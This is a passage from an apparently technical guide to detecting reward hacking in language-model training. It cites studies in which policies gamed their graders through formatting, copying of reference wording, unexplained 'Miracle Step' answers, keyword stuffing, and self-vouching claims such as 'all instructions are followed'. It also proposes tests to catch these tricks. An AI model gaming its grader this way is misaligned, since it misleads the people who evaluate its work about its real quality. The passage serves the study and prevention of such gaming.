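Su then replaced the long grading instructions, which included worked examples and rules for edge cases, with a five-line prompt for judging only whether the predicted answer is semantically equivalent to the reference. Su also removed the randomness from the judge's sampling, and has seen no reward hacking in many runs since. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the old prompt had failed in only 1 run of 16. If that was its true failure rate, 20 more runs with the old prompt would have had a 28% chance of showing no reward hacking. Regrading the 47 passed answers with the new prompt would be a quicker and more direct test, but Su doesn't report doing so.

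### How graders come to favour formatting

Preference data can teach a grader to favor formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on 200 pairs of answers for each feature, such as bold text. Each pair contained an original answer with the feature and a copy with only that feature removed. An unbiased grader would prefer the original about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in about 76%. Four of the six open models tested chose bold text more than 95% of the time.

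People have the same preferences, though less strongly. In 50,000 human votes from Arena, 38.8% of the preferred answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of the others. Some of that difference is probably justified, since answers with lists may also be better organised.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They started with a preference dataset from which they had deleted every example containing the feature. To this they added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the feature and the other didn't, and trained a reward model on the mixture:

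| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition, about 100 pairs at most, moved the preference for lists by 20 points. This is normally harder to do, because the experiment had removed every other example of lists, whereas an ordinary dataset would include pairs where the plain answer won, which would counteract the bias. Still, a developer who filters out formatted answers as a precaution may make the reward model easier to bias with the few that remain.

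Policies trained against these reward models picked up their preferences. The effect was strongest when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to rank. After one round of 20,000 prompts, this training produced about as much bold text and as many lists as training on 60,000 prompts with answers collected in advance, and later rounds added more. Even a policy trained against the reward model with no added pairs came to use heavier formatting.

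Correcting other biases in a reward model doesn't necessarily remove its bias toward formatting. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after another team retrained it on data designed to correct several known biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### When a format reward improves the answers

A score that rises because of formatting isn't always a sign of gaming. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on maths problems without telling them whether their answers were right. A solution earned 1 if its answer was in a valid mathematical format and 0 if it wasn't. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward for correct answers. The scores are average accuracy, in per cent, on three maths tests:

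| Model | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra maths training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the format reward produced 91% of the gain from the correctness reward. The two runs were almost indistinguishable for about 15 steps. Then the model trained with the format reward stalled and had barely improved further after 100 steps, while the other continued to learn.

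Xin and colleagues think that the models could already solve many of these problems, and that training taught them to present the solutions in a standard way. Some of the gain may be even more superficial, since accuracy can rise because answers start to appear where the grader looks for them, as Du and colleagues found in their maths run. Outside the Qwen family, the format reward matched the correctness reward with DeepSeek-Math-7B but achieved only 59% of the correctness reward's gain with Llama and 44% with Mathstral, so the Qwen results may not hold for other models.

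Developers can use this comparison in their own runs. If a short run that rewards only format produces the same gain as the real reward, the real reward probably hasn't taught the model any new mathematics yet. That gain isn't mimicry, because more of the answers are correct. It becomes mimicry when the format keeps raising the score but accuracy against the answer key no longer rises.

### Copying the wording of a reference

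Some developers reward answers for resembling a reference answer. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the word sequences that two texts share. Suppose the reference is "You should not take ibuprofen with warfarin because it raises the risk of bleeding." The reply "You should take ibuprofen with warfarin because it lowers the risk of bleeding" shares 12 of its 13 words with the reference, but following it could be fatal. The correct reply "No, the combination can cause a serious haemorrhage" shares only one word with the reference.

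Newer measures use neural networks to compare meaning instead of words, but models can learn to exploit these too. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models directly on six measures. When they trained an English-to-German model on BLEURT, one of the neural measures, the model's BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had learned to produce a clumsy German sentence about a well-situated hotel with helpful staff. BLEURT scored this sentence 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Two versions of the sentence, differing by one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations.

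The sentence probably came from the training data, which included many hotel reviews. Training with BARTScore, another neural metric, led a German-to-English model to repeat "Mallorca!" over and over. Nothing similar happened when models were trained with BLEURT to translate into English, so success in one language pair is weak evidence of success in another.

A falling BLEU score alone wouldn't have proved gaming. Training on another neural measure, COMET, also lowered BLEU by 15% in the English-to-German runs, but the other measures of meaning held up or improved. Yan and colleagues suggest that those translations stayed close to the reference's meaning but used different words. Scoring each output against the reference for some other prompt can distinguish the two cases, because a real translation should score badly against the wrong reference, while the hotel sentence scores well against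 any reference.

Specialist measures aren't necessarily safer rewards than general ones. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several rewards for a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. One, RadGraph-F1, measures the overlap between the medical findings in the report and those in a reference. Training on it improved only that score, and the reports became very short. Two general text-similarity measures, BERTScore and GLEU, improved every score in the comparison when used as rewards.

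The way a score counts matches also affects how a model games it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned reward for writing critiques that matched those of human reviewers. When the reward counted only how many human points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. A score that also penalised unmatched points worked for longer, but late in training the model started repeating identical critiques, and its reward rose again while its verdicts got worse.

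A model that answers from documents can copy those documents rather than a reference answer. A grader that checks statements against the sources will pass sentences copied from them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as reward hacking. It cites an earlier study of AI search engines in which more precise citations coincided with more copying and with answers that people found less useful.

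Even so, a crude similarity reward can work. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU as the reward for following instructions, with high-quality reference answers and challenging prompts. On four benchmarks, the resulting models were competitive with models trained against a reward model, and human evaluators rated their answers about as highly. BLEU would have given the hotel sentence no reward, because it only rewards words that appear in the right reference. But it still can't detect a missing "not", so these results are much stronger evidence for general helpfulness than for factual accuracy.

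### Right answers with unsound working

A reward based only on the final answer gives the same score to a valid derivation and to a correct guess presented as one. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a version of Qwen3-4B on maths problems with the correct final answer as the only reward. They then examined solutions that had earned this reward with faulty reasoning. In one problem, the model had to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies a certain equation for all positive integers n. It tried two pairs, and both failed. Then, without explanation, it tried f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, which is the correct answer. It checked only n = 1, made an algebra mistake, and declared the pair to be the only solution.

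Mang and colleagues call an unexplained jump like this a Miracle Step. In their hand-labelled sample, it accounted for 21 of 131 flaws:

| Flaw | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored conditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Miracle Step | 21 | Writes x = 1003 after some confused algebra |
| Generalising from a few cases | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims a rule for all n |
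| Unproved assumption | 18 | Assumes that the triangle is equilateral |
| Harmless error | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| |

A Miracle Step is more serious than a harmless slip because it leaves the answer unsupported, whereas a solution with a slip may still be mostly sound.

To find out where the answers came from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 83% of the problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. In one test set, the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model evidently had some access to the answers before it wrote any reasoning. Mang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised many of them, but they acknowledge that the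 evidence is correlational.

Training the same model with a reward for the quality of its working, using a rubric for each problem, reduced the number of Miracle Steps from 175 to 50.

Stronger models do this too. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined eleven models' solutions to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems, 3,528 in total. Among answers marked correct, the share without a valid derivation ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1. Across all solutions, correct or not, shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of those for textbook problems and 37.4% of those for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. These figures come from tests of finished models, so they don't show that grading during training caused the shortcuts.

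They also depend on what counts as a shortcut. Ren and colleagues ask three questions about a suspicious step:

1. Does it replace something essential that the problem was meant to test?
2. Does it avoid the required skill, instead of using it in an unexpected way?
3. Does the reasoning fail to establish the answer, and show only that the answer fits some of the conditions?

A solution is a hack if the answer to all three questions is yes. In Ren and colleagues' main example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack on all three grounds. The third is doubtful, because a number has only one factorisation into primes, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. However, the model avoided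 the number theory that the problem was meant to test, which matters on a test of reasoning but not to someone who only needs the primes.

### Checking the answer, the layout and the steps

The easiest check is to grade the final answer separately from everything around it. A program extracts the answer and compares it with the reference, allowing for rounding and equivalent algebra. When they don't match, a judge can compare the two short answers without seeing the headers, the context section or the confident conclusion. A person then reads the cases where this verdict differs from the training grader's. Counting the four combinations of the two verdicts, as in the SimpleQA table above, shows how much of the new credit is false. If a question has no short answer, the evaluator can pick the claim that matters most, such as the raised risk of bleeding, and check whether the response makes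 it.

The second check is to strip the formatting and grade the answer again. A program removes the headers, bold type and bullet marks and leaves every sentence in place. This is safer than the reformatting in Su's test, because a program that only deletes symbols can't supply a missing fact. The early answers need the same treatment, since some graders penalise plain text from any model. Here are some invented scores from a training grader:

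| Answers | Original | Stripped | Credit for layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Late in training | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

Removing the formatting eliminates half of the 0.30 rise in score. If a reference judge gives the late answers about the same score with and without formatting, the layout wasn't helping the reader much. The test is unreliable for recipes, tables, code and other content that needs its structure. The program that removes the formatting should keep the words that identify the final answer, or the score may fall simply because the grader can't find that answer.

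You can also leave the answers unchanged and instruct the judge to ignore their appearance. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives a prompt for grading maths that warns about headers, boxed answers and elaborate notation, and adds that "A beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong." A large drop in the score under such a prompt is a reason to suspect structural mimicry, but a small drop is less informative because the judge may not be able to follow the instruction.

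Checking the reasoning is harder. The checker has to decide whether each step follows from earlier steps or from an accepted fact. It shouldn't know whether the final answer is right, because a correct result makes weak reasoning look better. Ren and colleagues therefore hid the reference answer from their panel of three models, and no model judged its own solutions. The panel agreed with the verdicts of PhD-level experts 75.4% of the time. It wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions and missed 39% of the confirmed hacks, so when a panel like this finds no problem, that is only weak evidence that the solution is sound. The expert verdicts are an imperfect standard too, since only one expert labelled each solution.

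Criteria written for each problem seem to help detect right answers with unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues compared three detection methods using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. A process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution, got 0.38. A small language model with a list of common flaws got 0.55, and a model with a rubric for each problem got 0.69.

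Process reward models are a particularly risky choice when the policy is also training against them. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that they can give too much credit to plausible but incorrect steps, and argues that this is worse than rejecting good ones because it steers the policy towards bad reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition maths using only a process reward model's score as the reward. The reward climbed above 0.9 out of 1, while accuracy stayed below 4%. Low accuracy isn't surprising on problems that hard for a model of that size, but a useful checker wouldn't have given the solutions nearly full marks. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style. The policy learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning with one reward model, and so little with another that there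 was hardly anything to mark wrong.

A stricter prompt can also test the reasoning without relying entirely on a step checker. Ren and colleagues gave three strong models the same hard problems again, but forbade shortcuts and allowed them to reply that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of the prompt, reported accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that the panel judged both correct and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. If the models had been able to derive the answers they had been guessing, that share should have risen. But a strict prompt can also reduce the number of proper derivations. In physics, where few of the correct answers had relied on shortcuts, one version of the prompt cut the share of properly derived answers from 26.7% to 20.9%.

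## Detecting keyword stuffing and claims of compliance

Keyword stuffing exploits graders that give credit for the right words alone, regardless of layout. In a claim of compliance, the model writes that its answer meets the requirements, which it can do without the keywords.

### Graders that count words

The simplest case is a fixed rule that counts a word. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives the example of a restaurant review that must contain "delicious" at least five times. An answer that just repeats the word passes. The paper's sample of a good review also uses "delicious" seven times, so a high count isn't evidence of gaming. Another task asks for a company description that uses "innovation" at least three times. The sample hack uses the word three times in a row, then describes products that break and customers who leave.

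Testing companies had this problem long before language models. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) describes a 2002 study in which Powers and colleagues asked 27 people to write essays that would get a badly wrong score from e-rater, an automatic essay grader. Other critics built a website that generates essays. One of these essays, on aphasia (the loss of language), included the phrase "Man's greatest achievement" and got top scores from a program by the publisher Pearson. The website's creators suspected that the program rewarded varied sentences, good diction and chains of related words.

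Researchers responded with tests that change an essay's meaning and check whether the score changes too. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) uses the term overstability for scores that stay the same when they shouldn't. *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) found that essays with shuffled sentences were much harder to detect than off-topic essays. Shuffling keeps an essay's vocabulary but destroys its argument, so those scorers were apparently better at checking vocabulary than argument.

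### Judges that match the topic

A language model can tell a claim from a list of words, but expected words can still sway it. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) asked nine models whether passages were relevant to a search query and compared the answers with human judgements. On average, passages that GPT-4 correctly labelled relevant contained 74% of the query's words, those it correctly labelled irrelevant contained 69%, and those it wrongly labelled relevant contained 80%. For all nine models, passages wrongly labelled relevant contained a larger share of the query's words than those correctly labelled relevant, though for some the difference was only one percentage point.

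This could mean that the words misled the models, or that the passages were close to the topic and so hard to judge. To separate these explanations, Alaofi and colleagues inserted query words into random and irrelevant passages, and found that this strongly influenced the models. But *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) tried similar insertions on two LLM judges and found little or no effect, although inserting whole sentences fooled them easily. According to *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026), the effect of such insertions is still poorly understood. The nine models are also old, and labelling search results isn't the same as applying a rubric. It's safer to test a particular grader than to assume it has this weakness.

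### How judges give false credit

For rubrics, there is much more direct evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues collected every criterion in their four main runs that the training grader credited and all three reference judges rejected, 53,447 cases in total. (Their exploitation rate uses only the newly credited ones.) For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from all four judges, then wrote one sentence about why the training grader had gone wrong. Grouping these sentences gave three main kinds of error, each with two varieties. The examples in this table are invented:

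| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Text that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partial satisfaction of a compound criterion** | **36.0%** | | |
| One required part is missing | 32.9% | Warns against the combination and names a safer painkiller | "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin." |
| Too few items | 3.1% | Lists three signs of internal bleeding | "Watch for black stools and unusual bruising." |
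| **Implicit content treated as explicit** | **34.6%** | | |
| The judge infers a claim that isn't there | 17.9% | States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | "Paracetamol is a better choice for you." |
| The reason or qualifier is missing | 16.6% | Explains why ibuprofen is unsafe with warfarin | "Ibuprofen is unsafe with warfarin." |
| **Imprecise matching** | **29.4%** | | |
| A related idea replaces the required one | 8.3% | States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | "Taking both can upset your stomach." |
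| Only the topic matches | 21.1% | States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | "Bleeding is always worth discussing with your doctor." |

Keyword stuffing mainly exploits topic matching, the last row of the table. A policy can exploit many of the other errors without any special vocabulary. For example, it can gain just as much by writing half of what each compound criterion requires.

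The most common error was marking a criterion as met when part of it was missing. This accounted for a third of the false credit, even though Mahmoud and colleagues had told every judge to require all parts. The instructions made an exception for examples, so a criterion that says "such as" or "including" doesn't require everything on its list. If a criterion says "lists the signs of bleeding, including black stools, bruising and nosebleeds", the judge won't check for all three, even if the person who wrote it expects them.

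The mix of errors barely changed during training and differed little between medicine and science or between the weak and strong graders, even though the weak grader made about seven times as many errors. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors may therefore come from the general difficulty of checking rubrics rather than weaknesses of one model. But the method probably makes the mix look more uniform than it is, because both graders marked the same kinds of criteria and GPT-5.4 was prompted to leave out all subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each error. Some error categories also overlap. If a criterion requires a recommendation and a reason, an answer without the reason could count as partial satisfaction or as missing support.

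The sevenfold difference seems to have developed largely in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader wrongly credited only two to four times as many criteria as the strong grader (10.3% versus 4.8% in medicine, and 19.8% versus 5.5% in science). The comparison is rough because these figures use the panel's majority verdict, while the 53,447 cases required all three judges to agree. Still, it suggests that a small difference between graders on ordinary answers can grow large once a policy trains against them.

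### Answers that vouch for themselves

A policy can also address the grader directly. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes early training runs in which a model added phrases like "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the grader into giving high scores. The developers added a criterion against self-evaluation, and the behaviour tended to return when they removed it.

*OPD Before RL* measures how much such claims can be worth. It compares two runs that ended with the same reinforcement learning on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the rubric judge. They differed in how the model was prepared. In the copying run, the model first learned to imitate complete answers from a larger teacher model that could see the rubric and had instructions to maximise the score. In the feedback run, the model wrote its own answers, and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each next word.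 These are the results at step 600:

| | Copying run | Feedback run |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged by phrase matching | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The phrase matching covered mentions of the rubric and statements about the answer's own correctness, structure, length or numerical content. On a task to derive a formula from statistical physics, the copying run's answer included claims that the derivation was there, that it was "at least 7000 words long" and that it met the rubric criteria, and it got full marks. The feedback run's answer contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

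Qwen3-32B then graded the flagged answers again, with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. The new instructions lowered the copying run's average from 0.830 to 0.422, and the quotation check lowered it to 0.404. So the model that had originally given the credit could mostly detect the problem when told what to look for. But the same prompt both asked for quotations and warned against empty claims, so the result doesn't show which instruction helped.

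The feedback run's tiny drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because unflagged answers kept their original scores. With 1.7% of answers flagged, the average could fall by at most 0.017. To find out whether the unflagged answers deserved their scores, someone would have to regrade a random sample of them with the strict prompt. This would also show how much stricter grading lowers an honest answer's score.

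In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini did regrade every answer, using a similar prompt on a held-out set of science questions. Models prepared by copying scored 0.682 and 0.815 (for 3 and 7 billion parameters), and models prepared with feedback scored 0.735 and 0.829. The feedback models again scored higher, but the differences are far smaller than 0.404 against 0.889. One reason may be that GPT-4o-mini could withdraw credit only if it was highly confident that the answer as a whole substituted claims for content. The prompts and possibly the checkpoints also differed. The evidence that the copying run was gaming its judge is strong, but the size of the drop depends heavily on how the answers are regraded.

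*OPD Before RL* suggests that the teacher's answers contained some claims of compliance, which the model copied and reinforcement learning then amplified. The teacher had instructions not to mention the rubric, but it could still have described its answers as complete. Searching the teacher's answers for the same phrases would be an easy way to check, and is also worth doing before any training run that starts from model-written examples.

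### When the claim breaks the instruction

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, found claims of compliance that programs can check. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to follow instructions using rewards from several graders, then tested it on requirements such as word limits and capital letters. One of the graders, Rubric-ARM, compares answers by reading them, and Rubric-RM works similarly. Liu and Wang's own grader, ReVeR, can run a short program to count words or letters.

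| Training grader | Explicit claims of compliance, in 541 answers | Compliance statements, in 1,200 other answers | Capitalisation requirements failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1 | 14 | 4% |
| Rubric-ARM | 56 | 228 | 63% |
| Rubric-RM | 1 | 47 | 34% |
| ReVeR, two versions | 2 and 2 | 20 and 25 | 7% and 4% |

The Rubric-ARM model claimed compliance far more often than the others but complied least. On IFEval, which supplied the 541 answers, the share that met every requirement fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Under IFEval's looser rule, which also accepts an answer if it passes without its first line, last line or bold type, the figure was 75.4%. Many answers apparently failed only because of something the model added around them. For example, if a user asks for capital letters only, a closing sentence in ordinary type breaks the requirement.

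The Rubric-ARM model scored 9.1 points higher than the starting model on Arena-Hard, but only 2.5 points higher after correcting for style. Arena-Hard had also favoured a self-praising model in experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues.

Searching for claims of compliance doesn't catch every failure. The model trained with Rubric-RM made very few explicit claims but still failed a third of the capitalisation requirements. Rubric-RM is also a reading-only judge, so such judges don't always lead models to make these claims. ReVeR differs from both reading-only judges in how it writes rubrics and scores answers, and Liu and Wang trained each model only once.

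Even so, a program is the better checker for anything it can count, because a claim of compliance doesn't change the count. In one example, an answer had to contain the letter p at least 15 times. Answer A had 16 and answer B had 13. Across three repeats in each answer order, Rubric-ARM always preferred B, while ReVeR counted the letters and always preferred A.

### What makes a rewarded word easy to learn

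Whether a policy finds a rewarded word depends partly on how often it already uses it. For Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with a hidden bonus for a particular word:

reward = (1 − h) · visible + h · hidden

The visible part is the score on the task in the prompt. The hidden part is 1 if the answer contains the word and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the weight of the bonus. The model never learns that the bonus exists. In one series of runs, the task was to write a story about an ancient forest, with a different hidden word each time:

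| Hidden word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Even "Tuesday", which doesn't fit a story set in an ancient forest, was on its way to appearing in half the stories. Prime Intellect concludes that rare words are slow to exploit but not safe. But the starting rates of the rarest words are very uncertain. All the percentages are consistent with a sample of 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" would have appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. The results are informative about the order of the words but not about the exact relationship between frequency and speed.

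How well a keyword fits the topic may matter as well. "Copper" fit easily into the stories, as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves. "Tuesday" required a different kind of story, and nine other words the company was tracking became noticeably more or less common, with "iron" up by 20 percentage points. A shift in several loosely related words can therefore suggest that something else is earning the reward.

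The difficulty of the visible task also made a difference. For these runs, the hidden word was "silver" and the prompts set up to nine rules about sentences, letters and words:

| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half the answers had the hidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
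| Must pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Training compares answers to the same prompt, so if they all get 1.0 on the visible task, or all get 0, only the hidden word "silver" separates their scores. If the answers differ in how well they do the task, those differences also affect which ones score higher, and the bonus has less influence. For the same reason, banning the letter "v", which makes "silver" impossible in a fully correct answer, sped up the exploitation. The ban made a good visible score harder to reach, and the model learned to earn the bonus instead.

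Prompt instructions could also backfire. When the prompt told the model not to write about metals, its use of "silver" began rising sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without that instruction. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the rise began at step 53 instead of 66. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made related words more likely and that such small models handle "do not" poorly. Larger models may not have this problem. The company doesn't report repeating the runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

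In a real rubric, the rewarded words are usually on topic and already common. Many answers about warfarin will contain "bleeding" before any training, so a policy can find such words far sooner than an off-topic word like "Tuesday". This fits the results of Wang, Hao and colleagues, whose planted words took hold by step 116 in both of their datasets. If the model can't meet the criteria that need real knowledge, the expected words may be all that distinguishes one answer from another.

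### Four tests

The first test measures overlap with the rubric. For each criterion, a program removes common words and words that appear in the prompt, then calculates what share of the remaining words the answer contains. By itself this doesn't separate stuffing from improvement, as these invented figures show:

| Answers | Rubric words present | Criteria credited by the training grader | Criteria credited by the reference judge |
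|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 45% | 41% |
| Late, improved | 65% | 70% | 66% |
| Late, stuffed | 65% | 70% | 43% |

The cases to read are those where the keywords are present and the training grader gives credit but the reference judge doesn't. Long phrases copied exactly from the rubric are also worth checking, because the policy doesn't normally see the rubric. The rubric may have leaked into the training data, or many rubrics may use the same stock wording.

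The second test compares the policy's answers with answers that an expert has approved, because good answers don't always contain every expected word. In the search study by Alaofi and colleagues, the passages that the models correctly labelled relevant had only about three quarters of the query's words on average. The evaluator can count the expected words per 100 words of text in both sets of answers. A much higher density in the policy's answers is a warning sign.

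The grader needs a baseline as well. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rubric wording, found that the text of a criterion alone predicts a judge's verdict better than chance. This may not be a bias, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. To check, the evaluator can grade each criterion against an answer to a different question on the same topic. For example, an answer about ibuprofen and kidney disease shouldn't meet a criterion about warfarin and bleeding. If such mismatched answers often pass, the judge is matching topics.

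The third test is to make the judge quote its evidence, and the GPT-4o-mini prompt in *OPD Before RL* is a useful example. The judge receives the answer with numbered lines and decides whether an ordinary grader would mark each criterion as met, and whether the criterion is still met once the judge ignores text aimed at the grader. The judge must copy the supporting words exactly, and a program checks that they appear on the cited line. The judge may omit the quotation for properties of the whole answer, such as a clear structure.

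A quotation can match the answer exactly without supporting the criterion. For example, "Bleeding is always worth discussing with your doctor" would pass the program's check. A person, or a second judge that sees only the criterion and the quotation, still has to decide whether the quoted words make the claim. Hiding the rest of the answer keeps the second judge from filling in the missing part from context. But some claims are spread over several sentences, so the first judge needs to be able to quote all of them.

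The fourth test changes the meaning of a claim while keeping nearly all of its words. "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding" becomes "Ibuprofen doesn't raise the risk of bleeding", and the grader marks the answer again. Suppose the training grader and the reference judge both credited 200 true claims. If the training grader still credits 70 of them after the change and the reference judge credits 6, the training grader fails to detect the change in about a third of the claims. The evaluator has to change every sentence that makes the claim, or the grader may correctly give credit for one that remains. Criteria that only ask the answer to discuss a subject don't belong in this test, because a false statement about bleeding still discusses bleeding.

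Scrambling the words within a sentence works in a similar way, but a judge may mark the result down just because it's unreadable. Shuffling whole sentences, as in the essay research, is less useful with a rubric because each claim stays intact. Claims of compliance are even simpler to test, by deleting the sentence that praises the answer. If the score drops, the grader was giving credit for the praise.

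### When the words belong there

Expected terms belong in an answer when they help state something the reader needs. A correct answer about warfarin will almost always use the word "bleeding", and an expert will probably use more technical terms than a beginner. Sometimes the term is itself most of the required content, as "paracetamol" is when a criterion asks for a safer painkiller.

Replacing a term with a plain equivalent helps show whether the grader is rewarding the term or the claim it expresses. For example, "gastrointestinal haemorrhage" can become "bleeding in the stomach or gut" without changing the claim. If the score falls, the grader is rewarding the term, unless the criterion specifically asks for it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives a prompt under which the judge accepts the same meaning in any wording and rejects answers that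 cover only part of the criterion.

Whether wording is suspicious also depends on the question. *PReMISE* (2026) tells its judge to treat academic or corporate language as a red flag when it is wildly out of proportion to a casual question. "Anticoagulant potentiation" would be normal in a note between doctors but odd in a reply to someone with a headache. Such a mismatch is a reason to read the answer, but it doesn't prove gaming, because models can pick up a formal style from their training texts without being rewarded for it.

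Self-assessment can also be legitimate, as when a user asks the model to check its work against a list or state the word count at the end. The prompt in *OPD Before RL* exempts discussion of evaluation that the user requested. It also instructs the judge not to let a self-praising sentence cancel real evidence elsewhere in the answer, and not to treat ordinary mistakes or weak prose as gaming. An answer that says "I have listed three warning signs" and does list three should get credit for the list, but no extra credit for the announcement.

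## Detecting template responses

A template response can look harmless on its own. Suppose someone asks a model about ibuprofen and warfarin, and it replies, "It depends on your circumstances. Weigh the benefits against the risks, watch for problems, and speak to a qualified professional if anything changes." That person might find the reply cautious but thin. The fault is obvious only when the model gives the same reply to questions about a mortgage and a dispute with a landlord.

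### Why one answer shape spreads

Generic criteria let a polished template earn points without addressing the question, as in the museum rubric described earlier. Yang and colleagues add that such criteria recur across prompts. The same tidy bulleted summary earns the policy points for "well-organized" on a great many prompts, whereas a criterion about bleeding rewards it on only one.

The repeated headers and placeholder lists in their late outputs fit this account. In the science run, every late answer also hit the length limit. Yang and colleagues compared the ordinary run with one that hid a random half of each rubric at every step. The reference judge's verdicts at step 600 show what the templates left out. In science, the ordinary run met 41.9% of the criteria requiring a comparison, against 55.9% for the other run. The rates were closer on criteria requiring an example, at 59.5% and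 63.4%. In medicine, the widest gap was in adapting to the user's situation (31.3% against 44.0%), which a fixed answer can't do. That last figure is uncertain, though, because a third run that hid less of the rubric scored only 33.8%.

Cheapness matters as well as repetition. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as much as a correct decision about emergency care, and the model can produce the reminder almost for free. The paper measured this incentive before any training, by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the summed rubric reward changed:

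| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | about +1 |
| Name a concrete item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Deleting the most important advice from an answer changed the reward no more than rewording the answer did, while inserting a name raised it considerably. Training on this reward raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's own rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria that physicians wrote and training never used, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Length alone doesn't explain the fall, because cutting the answers by 42% didn't change the score on the physicians' criteria.

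### Disclaimers and other stock sentences

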